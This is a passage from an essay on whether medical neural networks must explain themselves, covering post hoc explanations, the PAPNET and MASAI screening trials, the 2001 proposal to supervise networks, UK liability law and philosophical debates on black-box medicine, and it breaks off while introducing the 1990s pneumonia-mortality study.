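*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, published in February 2026, accepts that these explanations only approximate what a network does but argues that they are still worth having. One of its better arguments uses an experiment by Wang and Yin, in which explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change when its inputs changed. The three-of-four rule is false, but it would help in the same way, because someone who used it to predict the unit's behaviour would be right for 15 of the 16 input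 combinations. The paper also cites an experiment in which radiologists did better with saliency maps, one of several studies of how explanations affect clinicians.

The paper also argues that doctors' own explanations often fail to match how they reached their conclusions, and people rely on them anyway. This is true, but I find it less persuasive. A patient or colleague can ask a doctor further questions, and the doctor is responsible for the answer. People may also put up with poor explanations from doctors because they rely on the doctors' training and record.

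A footnote in the paper gives an example of how an explanation can mislead. A manager turns down a proposal and blames a lack of money, when the real reason is fear of losing influence. The lack of money may be genuine and may even be a good reason, but the manager would still say no if the money arrived. An explanation that attributes a patient's high risk to an abnormal ECG could mislead a doctor in the same way. If the next ECG is normal, the doctor will expect the risk to fall, but it will not fall if the network was really relying on the patient's age.

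Post hoc explanations can match a network's reasoning by more than chance. The three Subset rules match their unit perfectly, and TREPAN's trees agreed with the heart disease networks on 94% of patients. Some critics therefore overstate their case too when they attribute any such match to chance, an objection the paper reports. Fidelity varies by method and network, so a hospital should ask how high it is and which patients it was measured on.

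The paper also recommends combining these explanations with "institutional" ones, which tell doctors how the developers designed a system, tried to avoid bias and worked with its intended users. Information about the system's reliability and known weaknesses can support them. Hart and Wyatt wanted much of this evidence for black boxes in 1990, and doctors can use it without knowing why the network gave a particular answer.

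Language models can explain a diagnosis in ordinary prose. If a doctor asks one why it diagnosed a heart attack, it may write a sensible paragraph about sweating and the ECG. MYCIN built its answers to such questions from a record of the rules it had used. The language model's paragraph is just more output from the network, so it can be medically sound and still misdescribe how the model reached the diagnosis.

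The doctor can check the medicine in the explanation by reading it, but needs an experiment to test its fidelity to how the model reached the diagnosis. The doctor can remove the sweating from the case and see whether the diagnosis changes, or ask a multiple-choice question again with the options in a different order. If the new order changes the diagnosis and the explanation still mentions only sweating and the ECG, it has left out something that affected the model's answer.

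## PAPNET: an unexplained network in cervical screening

PAPNET, a commercial system for screening cervical smears, used neural networks to pick out suspicious cells. A person then looked at photographs of those cells and made the diagnosis. The system did not give doctors the reasons that rule extraction was meant to provide. A laboratory in Leiden began using PAPNET on patients' smears in 1992, when Baxt's heart-attack networks were still research projects.

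### Finding a few cells among 300,000

A cervical smear is a scraping of cells spread on a glass slide. Screeners search it for cells with abnormal nuclei so that doctors can remove the tissue they came from before it turns into cancer. Most slides are normal, and an abnormal one may contain only a few such cells among more than 300,000, sometimes hidden by blood. The work is so tiring that the British programme limited screeners to four hours at a stretch. Willis, Barton and colleagues (2005), in *Cervical screening programmes*, a review for the NHS, cite a meta-analysis that put the sensitivity of the smear test at 51%. Some of the misses were not the screeners' fault, because some scrapings contain no abnormal cells.

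Mathilde Boon and Lambrecht Kok, who wrote about the Leiden laboratory's experience in a chapter of Dybowski and Gant's book, describe how PAPNET worked:

1. A robotic arm put the slide under a microscope with a colour camera, and a low-power scan mapped where the cells were.
2. At medium power, ordinary image-processing software located objects that might be abnormal, either single cells or clusters.
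3. One neural network scored the single cells and another scored the clusters, according to how closely each object resembled examples in a training library.
4. The camera took high-power photographs of the 64 highest-scoring objects from each network, and the system stored these 128 images with their positions on the slide.
5. A screener went through the images on a monitor and decided whether to examine the slide itself under a microscope.

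PAPNET selected the most suspicious objects on every slide without classifying the smear as normal or abnormal, so even a healthy smear produced a full set of pictures.

### What the screener could check

A PAPNET screener could look at a photograph of the cell and see whether the nucleus was too large for it, whereas a doctor who disagreed with the heart-attack network could examine only the network's weights. It therefore hardly mattered why PAPNET had given a cell a high score. If the network had reacted to a speck of dirt, the screener would recognise the dirt and go on to the next picture. Boon and Kok wanted to automate "only the search for diagnostic images", and an unexplained network was good enough for that.

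But looking at the pictures protects patients only from the network's false alarms. If the network ranked 64 harmless cells above a cancerous one, the screener would see only the harmless ones and might pass the smear as normal.

The risk depended on how a laboratory used the system. In quality control, PAPNET rechecked smears that a person had already examined and found normal. If it missed cancer cells, the first screener had missed them too, so the woman was no worse off than without it. In primary screening, PAPNET replaced the first examination, so a person might never see an abnormal cell that it failed to select. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved PAPNET only for quality control.

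The Leiden laboratory used PAPNET for primary screening. At first its screeners also examined more than 70% of the smears under the microscope, because they did not trust the network. This produced no new diagnoses, so they began to rely more on the pictures the network selected. By 2000 they had screened over 500,000 cases and found a few false negatives. In each case, according to Boon and Kok, the network had selected the abnormal cells and a person had misjudged them.

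That is encouraging, but the laboratory could investigate only the mistakes it knew about. Because it used the microscope less, it also had fewer chances to find cells that the network had left out. Boon and Kok were enthusiastic users, and their account has no comparison group.

A smaller study, *Comparison of Papnet-assisted and manual screening of cervical smears* (1999), examined 995 smears that people had already screened. PAPNET picked up four abnormal cases that manual screening had missed, and missed five that manual screening had found. But it selected no endocervical cells from 293 of the 749 smears that contained them. These cells come from the canal of the cervix and help to show that the sample was taken from the right place. Screeners using PAPNET also diagnosed inflammation or infection in only 49 cases, compared with 87 by manual screening. A screener could not have learned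 about these omissions from the 128 pictures.

### PRISMATIC and the other trials

The NHS research programme began sponsoring PRISMATIC, the largest British test of PAPNET, in January 1997. *Assessment of automated primary screening on PAPNET of cervical smears* (PRISMATIC Project Management Team, 1999) compared PAPNET with conventional screening on the same 21,700 smears. An independent expert then reviewed 2,906 abnormal smears and a random sample of 298 negative ones.

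Sensitivity was almost the same with PAPNET (82%) as without it (83%). The reported specificity was 77% with PAPNET and 42% without, which makes conventional screening look very poor at clearing healthy women. The choice of smears for review probably explains this, since most of those reviewed had been flagged and nearly all of the obviously normal ones were left out.

Willis and colleagues recalculated the specificities over the whole trial and got 98.6% for PAPNET and 96.5% for conventional screening. Their figures imply about 235 false alarms with PAPNET and 585 without it. If about 1,000 of the reviewed smears were really normal, those counts give almost exactly the published specificities of 77% and 42%. PAPNET reduced false alarms by more than half, but the original percentages greatly understated the specificity of both methods.

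PAPNET also cut the average time to screen and report a smear from 10.4 minutes to 3.9, mainly because the first examination fell from 7.4 minutes to 1.4. The true saving may have been smaller, because staff knew which method they were using and the timings apparently left out the time spent obtaining the image tapes.

PRISMATIC included some protection against cells that the network failed to select. When the pictures looked normal, a screener still gave the slide a quick look under the microscope, which took about two minutes. The trial therefore tested PAPNET together with this check, and its results do not show how safe it would have been to rely on the pictures alone.

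The 298 negative smears were the trial's only direct evidence about abnormalities that both methods had missed. Three of them turned out to be abnormal. At the same rate, about 170 of the roughly 17,000 smears that both methods had passed would have been abnormal. Because the sample was so small, the number could plausibly be anywhere from 35 to 500. Willis and colleagues thought a precise estimate would have needed more than 1,000 negative smears.

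Two other trials compared the methods on the same slides. In the table, a report of at least a mild abnormality counts as a positive result, but only a more serious abnormality counts as disease.

| Trial | Smears | Sensitivity, PAPNET / manual | Specificity, PAPNET / manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISMATIC, England | 20,008 analysed | 83.2% / 82.5% | 96.2% / 95.4% |
| Utrecht, the Netherlands | 6,063 | 61.5% / 63.4% | 91.8% / 92.0% |
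| Guanacaste, Costa Rica | 7,323 | 60.5% / 76.3% | 99.0% / 96.3% |

The Utrecht researchers used old smears and checked what had happened to the women over the next seven years. This follow-up could reveal disease that both methods had missed, which is one reason the sensitivities are lower than in PRISMATIC. The same four screeners used both methods, so differences between screeners are unlikely to have hidden a difference between the methods.

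In the Costa Rican trial, PAPNET looks considerably worse than manual screening at finding serious disease, but much of the shortfall seems to have come from how people graded the smears. American staff read the PAPNET images and Costa Rican staff did the manual screening, and the two groups may have graded abnormalities differently. If even a doubtful finding counts as positive, PAPNET's sensitivity rises to 86.0%, against 79.8% for manual screening, so the American staff had noticed something wrong in most cases of serious disease.

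A study in Zurich ran 1,200 smears through the whole PAPNET process twice. Boon and Kok report that the networks selected the diagnostic cells both times, but Willis and colleagues describe the agreement between the two sets of final results as poor, with a weighted kappa of 0.34 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Both accounts can be true if the pictures were adequate each time but people interpreted them differently. The study did not compare PAPNET with manual screening, and two rounds of ordinary screening might have agreed no better.

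None of this showed whether PAPNET prevented cancer deaths. A randomised trial in Leiden came closest, with 245,527 smears assigned to PAPNET and 109,104 to conventional screening between 1992 and 1997. Researchers found 52 invasive cancers in the PAPNET group and 19 in the other, or about 21 and 17 per 100,000 smears, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Even a real difference would have been hard to interpret, because a higher rate might mean that PAPNET had found more cancers early or prevented fewer. The trial did not report cancer stage by group.

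Seven women in the whole trial died of cervical cancer during about three years of follow-up, too few to compare death rates. Willis and colleagues also found no studies of whether women accepted automated screening or how it affected their quality of life. Their search for unpublished British research found 13 studies of automated devices, so the published results may not have been typical.

### Why PAPNET disappeared

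A week after PRISMATIC appeared in April 1999, Kmietowicz (1999) reported in *Computer system boosts accuracy of cervical testing* that PAPNET could be in use across the United Kingdom by the end of the year. Instead, its manufacturer, Neuromedical Systems, stopped trading that year. AutoCyte bought the rights to the technology but did not keep the device on the market.

PAPNET's price was a serious obstacle, and most insurers would not pay for it. According to CancerNetwork's *Automated Screening of Pap Smears Improves Accuracy*, American laboratories generally charged patients an extra $30 to $40 to have a smear rechecked with PAPNET, while a rival, AutoPap, added about $8. Relias Media's *Screening with PapNet is better, but cost/benefit ratio questioned* described a 1998 study that found PAPNET only slightly better than manual rescreening at 20 to 30 times the cost.

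*Studies show mixed results for Papnet* reports that finding one additional low-grade abnormality by rescreening with PAPNET cost an estimated $17,475 to $101,343. Many low-grade abnormalities disappear without treatment. The researchers thought screening more women, especially those who had never had a smear, would be much more cost-effective.

The company's marketing also antagonised pathologists. To sell a second check, the company had to suggest that the first was unreliable, yet it relied on the laboratories that did the first check to order the second.

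Opacity seems to have had little to do with PAPNET's failure. Willis and colleagues thought the main barrier to all automated screening was probably its high cost relative to its benefits. The history of AutoPap also suggests that opacity mattered little. AutoPap ranked slides by their likelihood of being abnormal, and the later version let laboratories file up to a quarter of them without human review. People had less opportunity to check AutoPap's work than PAPNET's, yet the FDA approved AutoPap for primary screening and it outlasted PAPNET. AutoPap relied more on conventional programming than on neural networks, which may have made it easier for its developers to explain, but a laboratory could not tell from the ranking alone why a slide had scored low.

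Laboratories that already had PAPNET did not abandon it quickly either. Boon told the British reviewers that PAPNET still screened a quarter of all Dutch smears in January 2002, more than two years after its manufacturer had closed.

PAPNET's history shows that doctors would let an unexplained network choose what they looked at, and this alone created a risk of missed cancers. It is weaker evidence that they would accept an unexplained diagnosis, because PAPNET never gave them a diagnosis.

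### The MASAI trial

MASAI, a recent Swedish trial of breast screening, dealt with that risk by counting the cancers that screening missed. In standard Swedish practice, two radiologists read every mammogram (breast X-ray). In the trial, an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score. According to Lund University, the score determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and the system also marked suspicious findings. Unlike PAPNET screeners, the radiologists could see the whole image, but a low score or an unmarked area might still have made them less watchful.

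The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI and left 19 out of the analysis. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) summarises earlier reports from the trial, which found that AI reduced the radiologists' screen-reading workload by 44% and increased the number of cancers detected by 29%.

Finding more cancers at screening is not necessarily a benefit, since some would never have caused harm. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, therefore looked at interval cancers. Screening did not detect these cancers, and doctors diagnosed them before the next round or within two years of the last scheduled one. They include cancers that both the network and the radiologist overlooked.

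HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) gives interval cancer rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. This showed that AI-supported screening was non-inferior, meaning not worse by more than a margin set in advance. The medical reference service epocrates reports a specificity of 98.5% in both groups and a sensitivity of 73.8% without AI. These figures and the 29% increase in detection imply the following approximate counts.

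| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents the lower interval rate as a 12% reduction in later diagnoses. But the difference is only 11 cancers, and chance alone would often produce a difference that large. The evidence that AI did not increase the number of missed cancers is much stronger than the evidence that it reduced them.

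The MASAI trial established this without anyone explaining the AI's risk scores. Because the researchers randomly assigned women to the two groups, they could compare the whole screening process, including any tendency of radiologists to rely too much on the AI. MASAI also followed all of its women to see who developed cancer, whereas PRISMATIC had to use 298 smears to estimate the cases that both methods missed.

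The study did not measure whether fewer women died of breast cancer, and its results may not hold for another country's patients or a later version of the software. The results also would not reveal every weakness in the network. A type of tumour that makes up one in 200 breast cancers would account for only about two of the 420 in the AI group. If the network always gave such tumours a low score, the overall results would look almost the same.

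## The 2001 proposal to test and supervise networks

The MASAI researchers tested a network in ordinary screening and measured the women's outcomes. In 2001 hardly anyone had done this with a medical neural network. Vanya Gant, a microbiologist, Susan Rodway, a barrister, and Jeremy Wyatt tried to explain why in the last chapter of Dybowski and Gant's book. They blamed uncertainty about what a network should do, who should supervise it and who would be liable for its mistakes. They proposed supervising networks much as doctors and laboratories are supervised.

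### The search for networks in use

Gant, Rodway and Wyatt searched Medline for articles on neural networks from January 1993 to March 2000 and found 3,101. Only 61 were labelled "clinical trial". They read those 61 abstracts and found no sign that anyone had given clinicians a network's output to guide real care. Using stricter labels, they found one article, which reanalysed data from a completed trial. They concluded that Medline held "0–1 articles" on the clinical use of network outputs. By contrast, a 1998 review had included 68 randomised trials of reminders and other decision support, none of which used a neural network.

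The search may have missed relevant studies. The researchers estimated that a search like theirs finds 50–60% of randomised trials. At 55%, if two trials existed, the chance of missing both would be 0.45², or about 20%. If three existed, the chance of missing all of them would be about 9%. A filter for trials would also miss a report from a hospital that had used a network and described the experience without running a trial. The researchers described all 61 studies as retrospective, although Baxt and Skora had tested their heart-attack network on newly arrived patients in 1996, so the filter probably missed that study too. But even ten missed articles would have been very few compared with 3,101.

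Gant, Rodway and Wyatt listed 18 recent applications, and in most of them the network had done better than doctors or a statistical method. Four had no comparison. One network correctly classified 100% of patients with bleeding in the brain as alive or dead, against 85% for logistic regression. A perfect score is a reason to check how the researchers tested the network. Many developers had not rigorously measured even their networks' accuracy, so a trial on patients would often have been premature.

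### From filtering data to making decisions

Gant, Rodway and Wyatt described clinical work as a "data refinery", in which each step involves less data but requires more insight. A pathologist looking at a skin biopsy picks out a few features from a mass of visual detail, such as nuclei of varying shape or cells that have broken through the membrane beneath them. The pathologist then interprets these features as a diagnosis, such as melanoma, and a stage. A surgeon uses both to decide whether to operate.

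The need for insight rises from one step to the next because the steps call on different abilities. Experienced pathologists recognise features instantly and reliably, but most cannot say how, and the explanations they do give are often rationalisations. A network that takes over this step therefore replaces a skill that pathologists could rarely explain anyway. Interpretation relies on a handful of features and on explicit, often written, definitions. A colleague can check whether a pathologist applied these definitions correctly, but could not check an unexplained network in the same way. Treatment decisions also depend on facts that may not be in the data, such as how much the patient fears an operation.

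Gant, Rodway and Wyatt thought networks could perhaps safely replace people at filtering data if rigorous experiments showed that they performed at least as well as experts. PAPNET had been used for such filtering. But a filter can also miss a cancer, and the scale measures the need for insight rather than the danger to patients.

The next example was further along the scale. Doctors look for clots with a ventilation–perfusion scan, which shows where air and blood reach the lungs. The images are so vague that some people called them "nebulograms from the Department of Unclear Medicine". Missing a clot can kill the patient, and so can giving anticoagulant drugs when there is no clot.

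Networks had learned to read these scans well. Gant, Rodway and Wyatt wanted developers to train them on the results of pulmonary angiography, a more invasive test that uses injected dye, because a network trained on radiologists' opinions could be no better than they were. Even then, they wanted the network to advise a radiologist, who would re-examine the scan in light of its answer and make the final decision.

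The hardest example was predicting death in intensive care. In 1996, Dybowski, Gant and two colleagues had published a network that predicted these deaths better than logistic regression. They had built it to learn which factors were associated with a poor prognosis. Another group's system made the same kind of prediction by different statistical methods, and it drew heavy criticism because people thought hospitals might use it to ration treatment.

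A doctor who withheld treatment because of such a prediction could not defend the decision by pointing out that the patient had died as predicted, because the lack of treatment might have caused the death. Gant, Rodway and Wyatt added that a hospital might still use the prediction to argue that the patient would have died even with treatment.

### A doctor has peers and a network has none

English courts judged doctors against their peers under the "Bolam test", named after a 1957 case. A patient could not win merely by finding experts who disagreed with the doctor if equally competent experts thought the decision reasonable. A radiologist could therefore misread a vague lung scan without being negligent.

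Gant, Rodway and Wyatt traced this leniency to confidence in doctors' training. They doubted that courts would extend it to a network, and argued that the law would no longer excuse mistakes once a machine took over from a person. Developers train each network for one task, so there is no body of similar networks to judge it against. People rely on satellite navigation because they trust the method or can check the result another way. With a network, they could examine the training and test the results, but they had no account of the mechanism in between.

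This argument does not clearly separate judging a network from judging the people who use it. A court cannot find a network negligent. It would ask whether a hospital had acted reasonably in relying on one, and a hospital, unlike a network, has peers it can be compared with. A hospital could defend its decision by citing other hospitals that use networks, although the first to use one would have none to cite.

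Later in the chapter, the three similarly thought that a hospital using a network for screening would have an arguable defence if the use was reasonable and in the patient's interests, the hospital had effective checks on the network's continued accuracy, and it had no reason to suspect errors. None of these conditions requires anyone to know how the network reached its answer. But they thought a hospital would almost certainly have no defence if it let a network decide who received an expensive treatment and ignored its doctors' judgement.

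### Whether a network is a product

The strict liability rules of the Consumer Protection Act 1987 might still help a patient who could not prove negligence, depending partly on how the hospital had obtained the network.

| What the hospital receives | Position under the Act, according to Gant, Rodway and Wyatt |
|---|---|
| A machine | A product |
| Something comparable to software alone | Not covered |
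| Software and hardware together | Covered if a software defect affects the machine's performance |
| Reports from a network that the manufacturer keeps | The reports are not a product, but the patient may be able to sue over a defect in the network |

PAPNET used the last arrangement, since laboratories sent their slides to the company. To sue the company, a patient would have had to show that the network caused the harm, not the person who later looked at the pictures. PAPNET stored the pictures, so an expert could have checked whether they included the abnormal cells. A network that gave only a diagnosis would have left less evidence to examine.

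Gant, Rodway and Wyatt also wanted hospitals to set up departments of "Neural Networking and Decision Support" to maintain networks and check their quality. But a hospital with such a department might count as a producer and become strictly liable, so better supervision might increase its legal risk. The three thought this might be a necessary consequence of progress.

If the Act did not apply, a patient could try to sue the maker for negligence. The patient would have to show that the harm was foreseeable, that the relationship with the maker was close enough, and that it was fair to impose a duty. Patients in a national screening programme would probably qualify, because the maker knew whom the network was for. Makers could not use a contract to escape liability for deaths or injuries caused by their negligence, but they could limit their liability for financial losses if the limit was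 reasonable. In a 1997 case about faulty software that had led a council to set a local tax too low, the courts rejected a limit of £100,000.

### The six-point protocol

Gant, Rodway and Wyatt ended with six rules for using networks in clinical practice:

1. A network must be used to benefit the individual patient rather than patients as a body. Nobody should use one to predict outcomes in order to save money or allocate resources.
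2. Randomised trials must justify each specific use.
3. A national panel of clinicians and statisticians should set the balance between sensitivity and specificity separately for each use.
4. Hospitals should use networks only where they have direct access to experts in design, implementation and quality control.
5. Statutory bodies should supervise networks under a code of "Good Network Practice".
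6. If nobody can yet check a network's output against known scientific data, doctors should use it only for patients or volunteers who have been fully informed and have consented.

The second rule repeats Wyatt and Altman's demand for trials that test whether a model helps patients. Even a network with 100% diagnostic accuracy may not help anyone if doctors already choose the best drugs.

The first rule is harder to apply. A strict reading might have forbidden the system in the MASAI trial, which used risk scores to save radiologists' time. A ban also wouldn't free hospitals from allocating resources, because someone has to decide who gets the last intensive care bed.

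*“Just” accuracy?* argues that allocating medical resources fairly requires explainable AI. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* describes why explanations matter in disputes about ending treatment. Patients and families often do not know whether doctors want to stop because the treatment would not work or because resources are short, and a black box can make this harder to find out. The paper also considers the reply that a more accurate prediction might make up for the lack of transparency. That reply is stronger when the dispute is about the patient's chances than when the family suspects rationing, because an accurate forecast does not tell them the reason for the decision.

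### "Probably of no consequence"

None of the six rules requires a network to explain itself. Gant, Rodway and Wyatt wrote that a network being a black box was "probably of no consequence", because people accept human decision-makers who cannot easily define their reasons. Yet elsewhere in the chapter, their table lists what a predictive model must do in different roles, and a model in each role must also meet the requirements for the roles above it.

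| What the model is for | What it must add |
|---|---|
| Health policy and management | Predictions accurate to within about 50% |
| Biomedical research | Accounts for most experimental results and answers "what if" questions |
| Teaching students | Plausible scenarios and the ability to generate explanations |
| Care of groups of patients | High accuracy for groups, coverage of most kinds of case, validity at other institutions and modest data needs |
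| Grading outcomes in clinical trials | Good accuracy on each case, sensitivity to important differences and reliability in different hands |
| Low-risk tests or treatment for an individual | Recognition of unusual cases, reasonable calibration, good discrimination and an explicit model with explanations |
| High-risk choices for an individual | Good calibration and high discrimination |

By this standard, a network that cannot produce explanations for its outputs should not guide even a low-risk treatment. It is then hard to argue that its opacity does not matter.

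One way to reconcile the two passages is to say that supervision can replace explanation, but then the table should have listed supervision as a requirement instead of explanations. Patients trust a pathologist's eye, even though its workings are opaque, because the pathologist has passed examinations, keeps up with training and works under a professional body. If a network were supervised as strictly, perhaps its opacity would not matter either.

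Separating the steps in the refinery works better. The pathologist cannot explain how features are recognized, but interprets them using definitions that anyone can read. The comparison with human experts therefore supports accepting an unexplained network for filtering data, but not for advising on treatment. This fits the rest of the chapter, since the paragraph after the remark about black boxes calls filtering large, complex sets of data the most promising use of networks, though it does not quite fit the remark itself, which is about "decision-makers".

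The protocol would still let a network guide an individual's treatment after a successful trial, even if nobody could explain its advice, but the table would not allow this. Closing the gap means either adding a seventh rule or dropping the table's requirement for an explanation.

The comparison with human experts also has limits. As *AI in Cardiac Imaging* points out, one can question a person about a decision. In *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence*, which brings together interviews and other qualitative research, one clinician remarks, "We work in a complete black box; they don't question us". Yet clinicians in the same research particularly wanted an explanation when the AI disagreed with them. Different doctors also have different blind spots, whereas a network has the same ones at every hospital that installs it.

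### Drugs that nobody could explain

Dybowski and Gant argued that people should judge a network, like any other statistical model, by its tested performance. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, made a broader case for this. He began with the idea, from the expert systems tradition, that a system should justify its advice by citing the causes at work in a disease and the principles of treatment. MYCIN's tetracycline rule lacked this kind of justification.

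London replied that medicine often has no such justification. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and nobody is certain how lithium steadies mood. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, quote his conclusion that results from rigorous testing are often more reliable than the theories meant to explain them. If doctors can prescribe lithium because trials show that it works, they should be able to follow a network's advice for the same reason.

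Chan (2023), in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, replied that doctors who prescribe lithium still know why they chose it. They know that the patient has unstable moods, what sort of people took part in the trials and how often the treatment succeeded. With a black box, they may know only the chance of success it gives a treatment. They cannot tell which facts about the patient counted most in the recommendation.

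Chan is right that these are different kinds of ignorance. Doctors who prescribe lithium don't know how the drug produces its effect, whereas doctors who use a network don't know how it arrives at its advice for a patient. But a trial can give doctors a reason to follow the network too. If patients did better when their doctors followed its advice than when they did not, a doctor could tell a similar patient, "People like you did better when their doctors used this program." That is much the same reason as the one for lithium, although it supports a policy of following the network and cannot show that a particular piece of advice is right.

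Doctors also need to know who counts as a similar patient. Blackman and Veerapen suggest comparing the patient with the people in the network's training data, as one would with the people in a drug trial. Chan answers that even if the data included people of the patient's age and ethnicity, nobody could tell whether the network gave those facts any weight. This is true, but the average result of a drug trial does not show how much a patient's age matters either.

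Another objection is that the results of drug trials apply more widely than those of network trials. Blackman and Veerapen quote the example of a network for diabetic eye disease that outperformed specialists during its development but could not grade many images at a hospital in Thailand because of poor lighting. They reply that such failures reflect the quality of the algorithm and its training data, and that a wrong answer can come with a sensible-looking explanation. The example supports them, because staff did not need an account of the network's reasoning to see that the images were ungradable. The hospital needed a local test, as Wyatt and Altman had demanded for prognostic models in 1995.

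### What doctors owe their patients

Chan bases his main argument on the American Medical Association's code of ethics, under which doctors owe patients effective care that respects their dignity and autonomy. He argues that doctors cannot provide such care unless they can explain their diagnoses and recommendations. This argument would apply even to accurate networks.

Some of Chan's reasons are practical. A patient who receives an upsetting diagnosis may refuse to believe it, and an explanation can remove doubts that would delay treatment. It can also help a patient keep taking a drug with unpleasant side effects. He cites research in which patients followed their treatment more closely when their doctors answered all their questions. Other reasons concern the patient's choice of treatment. A network might rank the treatment that gives the longest life first, while the patient would accept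 a shorter life with less pain. The doctor can describe the side effects of each option, but the patient may still not know why the network ranked one first.

These reasons do not all require the same explanation. A patient who asks "Why do you think I have cancer?" might want to see the biopsy result, which a doctor can show without knowing what led a network to suggest the biopsy. A patient choosing between treatments needs to know their likely effects. Only someone who asks why the network ranked one treatment above another needs an explanation of the network itself.

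Chan allows two exceptions. Doctors may use a black box as a "co-pilot", much as a writer uses a spellchecker, if they can confirm its suggestion independently. They may also use one, as they would an experimental treatment, for consenting patients whose condition is so desperate that they have little to lose. If a doctor disagrees with the network's answer and cannot confirm it, Chan thinks the doctor may follow their own judgement, or tell the patient about the disagreement and let the patient choose.

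How much the first exception allows depends on what counts as confirmation. In Baxt and Skora's 1996 study, the network found at least 17 heart attacks that the physicians had missed. If confirmation had required a doctor to review the same findings and agree with the network, some of those patients would probably have gone undiagnosed. If a doctor could confirm the diagnosis with a blood test, the network's reasons would hardly matter. Doctors can often confirm a diagnosis this way, but they can confirm a prediction that a patient will die within a month only by waiting. The sixth rule of the 2001 protocol similarly required consent for outputs that nobody could yet check.

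A patient may also want an explanation after something has gone wrong. *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care* presents an invented case in which an AI system rates a confused woman's risk of sepsis as low. Staff put off a senior review, and she develops septic shock. The system relied heavily on heart rate, which a drug she takes had kept down. The investigators cannot find out why the system gave little weight to her confusion, and the company refuses to disclose the model.

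The company's secrecy is part of the obstacle, so the case mixes two problems. The investigators also work out a good deal from the drug and the heart rate. But the staff still could not fully explain the error to the woman, and a good trial result from before her illness would not help them do so.

### Diagnoses without a known cause

Blackman and Veerapen compare unexplained AI with two ordinary kinds of diagnosis. An idiopathic disease has no known cause, and a diagnosis of exclusion is what remains when doctors have ruled out the alternatives. For example, a doctor diagnoses Bell's palsy, a weakness on one side of the face, after checking for signs of a stroke and other causes. Patients consent to treatment in such cases although nobody can tell them exactly what went wrong. On this view, informed consent depends on understanding the likely benefits and harms rather than the mechanism.

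This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that consent requires a complete causal explanation. It is less effective against Chan, because a doctor who diagnoses by exclusion can list what was ruled out and how, even if the cause of the illness is obscure. A colleague can inspect that reasoning and might notice that nobody had tested for Lyme disease, which can also weaken the face. With a black box, the doctor may understand the disease well but have no idea why the network gave that diagnosis.

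Blackman and Veerapen make a stronger point when they say that critics often confuse using an unexplained network with letting it decide alone. They find the case against autonomous black boxes compelling, but a doctor who uses a network still has the history, the examination and other tests to discuss with the patient. Chan accepts part of this point with the co-pilot exception. The remaining disagreement is about cases where the network's advice outweighs everything else the doctor knows. Blackman and Veerapen reviewed 34 publications on whether clinical AI must be explainable and found neither a consensus nor a trend towards one.

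### Whether clinicians may prefer a readable model

London also argued that demanding explanations can harm patients. Suppose 200 patients have a disease, and a readable model finds 90% of them while a black box finds 95%, with equally few false alarms. Choosing the readable model means missing ten more patients. London called a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" unless there was concrete assurance that other benefits made up for such risks.

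Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, tried to show what those benefits might be. They pointed out that a network helps nobody if clinicians refuse to use it. Even if clinicians refuse out of prejudice, a designer who wants to help patients has a reason to build something they will accept. But clinicians do not always refuse, as intensive care doctors' use of APACHE III showed. They also cited interviews in which some pathologists were content for an AI to mark suspicious areas without being very accurate, because the pathologists would examine those areas themselves. Accuracy is therefore not always the priority, but the interviews do not show that the pathologists wanted reasons.

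They then argued that clinicians might be justified in their preference, because an accurate output improves patients' health only if a doctor interprets it and acts on it. Hatherley and colleagues describe "algorithmic aversion", in which people keep rejecting a program's advice even after seeing it perform well. This aversion is most common among experts, after the program has made a mistake, and when users find it opaque. In the example above, if doctors acted on every correct warning from the readable model but on only 90% of those from the black box, they would treat 180 patients with the readable model and 171 with the black box, so the less accurate model would do more good.

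London can accept this calculation, since he asked only for evidence of an offsetting benefit. But the 90% is invented, and a real hospital would have to measure the actual figure. Readable models can also be accurate without improving health, because doctors may misunderstand them, ignore them or trust them too much. Hatherley and colleagues based part of their case on the lack of evidence that even the most accurate medical AI benefited patients. MASAI has since weakened that point by testing an AI system in real screening, although it did not compare the system with a readable one.

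Hatherley and colleagues object to a blanket preference for accuracy, just as London objects to one for simplicity, but they do not conclude that hospitals should reject black boxes. They also cite Rudin's argument that developers often need not choose between accuracy and simplicity, because readable models can match neural networks when the data consist of meaningful measurements, as medical records often do. Rudin would allow a black box in high-stakes decisions only after someone had shown that no readable model was as accurate. Developers would therefore have to seriously try to build a readable model first, and Rudin suspects that many never try.

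## The pneumonia network and the asthma rule

Critics of opaque medical models most often cite a pneumonia study from the 1990s. A Pittsburgh research group trained a neural network to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The group decided not to use the network after another program produced the rule that people with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia.

The asthma rule came from a program that wrote readable rules, not from the neural network. No hospital used the network, and it harmed nobody. People who retell the story often say instead that the network produced the rule, or that a hospital followed it and sent asthmatic patients home.

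### Choosing patients to treat at home

The group wanted to identify patients whom doctors could safely treat at home with antibiotics. Home treatment was much cheaper and usually more comfortable, and it spared people with weak immune systems the risks of a hospital stay.

*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods on the records of 14,199 adults treated for pneumonia at 78 American hospitals in the late 1980s. About 11% had died. Each record contained 46 facts from the start of the hospital stay, such as age, breathing rate and whether the patient had asthma. The researchers trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

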